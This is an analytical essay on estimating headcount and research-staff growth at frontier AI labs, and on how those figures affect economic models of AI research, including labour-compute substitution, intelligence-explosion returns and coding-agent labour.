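Longer intervals reduce these errors but can combine periods with very different growth rates. Between its 2016 tax form and March 2026, OpenAI grew about 1.6× a year. Errors of a factor of 1.2 at both ends would change that by only about 4%. But the company grew much more slowly than this between 2018 and 2022 and much faster afterwards, so 1.6× is a poor guide to its recent growth.

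### Why the published estimates differ

The LessWrong post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimated in 2025 that headcount was growing 2× a year at OpenAI, 2.4× at Anthropic and 1.4× at DeepMind. These estimates drew heavily on vendors' figures. The post's estimates using Epoch AI's dataset instead were 1.7× for OpenAI and 3× for Anthropic.

Switching from vendors to the press lowered the growth estimate for OpenAI and raised it for Anthropic. At OpenAI, the vendors' figures rose faster than the press figures after 2023, widening the gap between them. At Anthropic, the press figures started well below the vendors' and then converged with them, so the press series shows faster growth. The prospectus supports the press series for Anthropic.

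The estimate of 1.7× for OpenAI is lower than recent press counts imply. This is most likely because Epoch AI's records for the company go back to 2016, so the estimate includes the early years, when growth was slower.

The 1.4× growth estimate for DeepMind is the least reliable of the estimates. Half of its data points came from one source, and the series covers the period of the merger with Google Brain, which added staff to the count without any hiring.

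### Extrapolating to 2033

The post's author extended both sets of trends, describing the exercise as reckless.

| Company | Employees in 2025 (mainly vendors) | Projection for 2033 (mainly vendors) | Projection for 2033 (Epoch AI's data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 1.8 million | 180,000 |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4 million | 9.4 million |
| DeepMind | 6,700 | 80,000 | – |

With 9.4 million employees, Anthropic would have more staff than Walmart (about 2.1 million) or the whole American technology industry (about 6.4 million). Even at its cash cost per employee in the third quarter of 2026, about $38,000 a month, it would spend $4.3 trillion a year on staff, excluding stock. If the vendor-based trend continued to 2047, Anthropic would have 600 billion employees, more than 70 times the number of people alive today.

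The choice of data also matters far more over eight years than over one. Growth factors of 1.7× and 2× differ by less than a fifth, but after eight years the faster one produces a company about 3.6 times as large. This difference and the vendors' higher starting figure together account for the tenfold gap between the two projections for OpenAI.

Newer counts allow a check of the vendor-based trend over a shorter period. The trend would have put Anthropic at about 5,500 employees in September 2026, close to the 5,300 in its prospectus. The match was partly luck, because the starting figure was probably about 17% too high and the growth rate too low, and these errors offset each other. For OpenAI, the same method gives about 10,500 employees in March 2026, more than twice the press figure.

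### Growth in the latest counts

The next table shows growth recalculated from the best pairs of counts available in early December 2026. The figures are for headcount, except DeepSeek's, which are estimates of technical staff.

| Laboratory | Period | Counts | Growth factor | Logarithmic rate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2023 to March 2026 | 770 to 4,500 | 2.1× | 0.76 | Both counts come from the press |
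| Anthropic | December 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 2.7× | 0.99 | Says nothing about changes within the period |
| Anthropic | January 2023 to September 2026 | 85 to 5,300 | 3.0× | 1.10 | Includes growth from a very small base |
| Google DeepMind | March 2023 to March 2025 | 2,500 to 5,600 | 1.5× | 0.40 | Includes transferred teams |
| Zhipu | June 2025 to June 2026 | 883 to 981 | 1.1× | 0.11 | Follows a round of cuts |
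| DeepSeek | December 2024 to April 2026 | 125–210 to 200–360 | 1.4–1.5× | 0.35–0.40 | Relies on guesses about interns and missing staff |

Comparing Anthropic's two rows largely resolves the disagreement over its growth. Measured from January 2023, its growth is 3×, the same as in Epoch AI's data, but the company has grown somewhat more slowly since the end of 2024.

DeepSeek's growth factor is less precise than it looks, because it compares the lower estimate for 2024 with the lower one for 2026, and the upper with the upper. Comparing the upper estimate for 2024 with the lower one for 2026 gives a slight decline in staff, while comparing the lower estimate for 2024 with the upper one for 2026 gives growth of 2.2× a year. Meta isn't in the table because its AI division has a usable count for only one date.

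OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined grew more slowly than either OpenAI or Anthropic alone, because Google DeepMind is the largest of the three and grew most slowly. If OpenAI and Anthropic grew steadily between their known counts, the three had about 8,900 employees in total in March 2025. A year later they had about 14,200 if Google DeepMind grew 1.15×, or 15,600 if it grew 1.4×, so their combined growth was between 1.6× and 1.75×. A study that uses OpenAI alone to represent frontier laboratories will probably overstate how fast their staff are growing.

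### When the research share changes

Research staff equal the research share multiplied by headcount, so their growth depends on both:

growth in research staff = growth in headcount × growth in research share

If a laboratory's headcount triples in two years while its research share falls from 60% to 40%, its headcount grows 1.73× a year (the square root of 3). Its research staff only double, because 3 × (40 ÷ 60) = 2, so they grow 1.41× a year. Assuming a constant research share would overstate annual growth in research staff by a factor of 1.22.

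The size of this error depends only on the ratio between the two shares and the time between them. A fall from 30% to 20% has the same effect as a fall from 60% to 40% over the same period. An analyst who defines research too broadly can therefore still get the growth right, provided the definition inflates the share by the same proportion at both dates. Headcount growth can also understate the growth of research staff, as when a company cuts its sales staff and keeps its researchers, which raises the research share.

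OpenAI is the only laboratory with public counts of research staff for two dates several years apart. It had about 130 in August 2022 and, by Mark Chen's count, 500 in November 2025. Research staff therefore grew 1.5× a year, compared with 2.15× for total headcount. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.41 and 0.77, so using headcount would nearly double the measured growth of research labour.

This comparison depends on how Chen defined the research team. If his 500 excluded the 200 people who work on safety, and all 200 did research, growth would be about 1.7×. If he left out enough researchers that the true number was 1,000, growth would be about 1.9×. The shift towards sales jobs in OpenAI's vacancies suggests that at least part of the gap between research and headcount growth is real.

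### Headcounts in the Whitfill and Wu panel

A changing research share affects more than growth rate calculations. Whitfill and Wu used headcounts to study whether a shortage of compute would hold back AI research if AI systems could do the work of researchers. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how readily a laboratory replaces one with the other when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a large supply of AI researchers could make up for limited compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers achieves little without more compute for experiments.

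The paper lists panel data for four laboratories: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, and DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024. Those ranges add up to 25 firm-years (one company in one year), but the main results use 27, so the ranges probably leave out two observations.

For each firm-year, Whitfill and Wu compared compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute:

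ln(research compute ÷ headcount) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Each company has its own constant, which accounts for lasting differences between companies. The elasticity is high if laboratories use much more compute per person when pay rises relative to the cost of compute.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. But larger models require larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu estimated a second version that measures compute by how many experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its leading models. That version gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without extra experiments.

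The estimates were broadly similar with only DeepMind's data (2.30 and −0.01) and without 2024 (2.64 and −0.13). The paper also describes the results as similar when the price of compute was calculated differently, but the first version's estimate then fell to 0.89, below 1 instead of above it. Its standard error was 0.10, so that test can't establish whether compute and research staff are substitutes or complements.

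Using whole-company headcounts does no harm if each company's research share stays the same over time, even if the shares differ between companies. Suppose that every year 60% of OpenAI's staff and 30% of DeepMind's do research. Compute per employee is then 60% of compute per researcher at OpenAI and 30% at DeepMind, and each company's constant absorbs the difference.

A share that falls over time does cause a bias. Headcount then grows faster than research staff, so compute per employee rises more slowly than compute per researcher. Since wages were rising relative to the price of compute, the laboratories' response to that change looks weaker than it was, and the estimated elasticity is too low. If the share fell from 60% to 40% while the relative price of labour rose tenfold, the elasticity would be too low by about 0.18:

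ln(40 ÷ 60) ÷ ln(10) ≈ −0.18

That would hardly matter for an estimate of 2.58. The size and direction of the bias are harder to predict in the version with experiments, because it also adjusts for the compute each company uses in training.

Mistakes in individual headcounts pull the estimated elasticity towards 1 when they change both sides of the equation by the same proportion. This can happen for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, which together make up 13 of the 27 firm-years, because Whitfill and Wu calculated average pay for those years by dividing staff spending by headcount. If PitchBook's headcount for one of those years is 20% too high, compute per employee and average pay both come out 17% too low. The estimate of 2.58 could therefore be too low and the estimate of −0.10 too high.

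Better headcounts alone wouldn't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu consider research compute their coarsest variable because they assume it was one-third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Choosing between the two versions of the model also changes the result far more than any plausible correction to the staff numbers would.

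### The labour growth rate of 0.85

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a labour growth rate of about 0.85 a year, based on OpenAI's staff counts after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The article's appendix specifies that its growth rates are in base e, so 0.85 is equivalent to 2.34× a year. Tadepalli uses almost the same rate, 0.86.

A footnote elsewhere in the article fits the other reading better. It describes AI companies as almost doubling their headcounts each year, which would naturally describe growth of 85% but not of 134%. But the footnote may refer to AI companies in general, since several of them were growing more slowly than OpenAI.

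Press counts support reading 0.85 as a logarithmic rate rather than as growth of 85% a year. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to about 3,000 sometime in 2025. Its logarithmic rate was 0.86 a year if it reached 3,000 in July, 1.08 if it did so in January, and 0.71 if in December. Growth of 85% a year is a logarithmic rate of only 0.62, which is too low for any date in 2025. The rate between November 2023 and March 2026 was 0.76, so 0.85 may be slightly too high for OpenAI's more recent growth.

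The larger problem is that 0.85 measures the growth of OpenAI's whole staff. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures research effort by the number of researchers alone, so any error in their growth directly changes the estimated return to research. Suppose software efficiency doubles three times in four years and a laboratory's headcount doubles four times. The return appears to be 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If research staff doubled only twice, the return is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. Halving the measured growth of labour doubles the return, in this case moving it from below 1 to above 1. The figures for OpenAI's research team suggest a correction of nearly that size.

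Ho and Whitfill's own calculation is less sensitive because it includes compute. They estimate that a 1% increase in compute raises research effort by 0.67%. If labour accounts for the other 0.33, their growth rates of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software efficiency give:

1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Halving the labour rate to 0.425 raises the return by only 14%, rather than doubling it, but that still takes it from below 1 to about 1.09. Reading 0.85 as a percentage would raise it less, to about 1.02.

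Staff data also affect the weights in this calculation, because Ho and Whitfill set compute's weight to its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute at 59%. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff and included share-based pay and a broader set of research costs, the share rose to about 75%, and 0.67 is the average of the two shares. Uncertainty about which employees do research therefore affects the estimates of both labour's weight and its growth.

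### Research work by AI agents

All of these calculations count only people as labour. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025. They consider this very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, so they repeated their estimates without 2024. By late 2026, AI systems were contributing research labour.

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which Epoch AI published on 5 October 2026, found that researchers at the company were rapidly increasing their use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. The analysis values this use at API prices, the rates outside developers pay to run OpenAI's models. Its breakpoint fits let the growth rate change at certain dates, so the monthly doubling describes only the most recent period. If that rate continued for a year, use would grow about 4,000-fold.

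Figures from OpenAI are consistent with this pace. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day by mid-August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), citing figures OpenAI published on 18 November, puts the October median at $2,400, which is two doublings in about two months. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues measured the amount of text the models produced instead of its price. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025, or one doubling every five to six weeks.

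At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use about $50,000 of agent work in a month of 21 working days. That is more than the $38,000 a month in cash costs for an average Anthropic employee, although OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models.

Agents' running time has grown more slowly than spending. Before June, agents at OpenAI had run for fewer hours in total than the humans in the research organisation had worked. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI reports that the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher by October, which implies a doubling time of a little over two months.

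These averages also depend on who counts as research staff. OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. This group may be larger than Chen's core team of 500, so multiplying 500 by 5.7 wouldn't reliably give the total agent work.

An agent-workday is also not equivalent to a day's work by a person, because agents may spend hours on an approach that fails, and several may work on the same problem. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. Part of that improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. In the months up to August, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's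 figures.

Measuring finished work avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the days on which someone contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The contributors were also building a product, so researchers' experience may differ.

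The effect also appears at Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although this was not a controlled experiment. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own estimate, the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's headcount doesn't reflect either change.

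A survey at OpenAI offers one way to convert agent use into equivalent staff. The median respondent, out of 101, would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the full team without them, agents multiply each person's work by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. Counting every agent-workday as a full human workday instead gives a multiplier of 6.7, the researcher's own workday plus 5.7 agent-workdays.

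The table applies both multipliers to one year of growth at OpenAI, assuming that agents contributed almost nothing at the start of the year.

| Value of agents' work | Growth using headcount (2.1×) | Growth using research staff (1.5×) |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| Survey answer (1.67) | 3.5× | 2.5× |
| Equal to human work, hour for hour (6.7) | 14× | 10× |

The survey multiplier is probably more accurate, though it relies on people's guesses about a hypothetical trade. With that multiplier, research labour at OpenAI grew about 2.5× over the year, close to the 2.1× growth in headcount. Headcount would then be a reasonable measure for that one year, but only because counting too many salespeople roughly offset leaving out AI agents.
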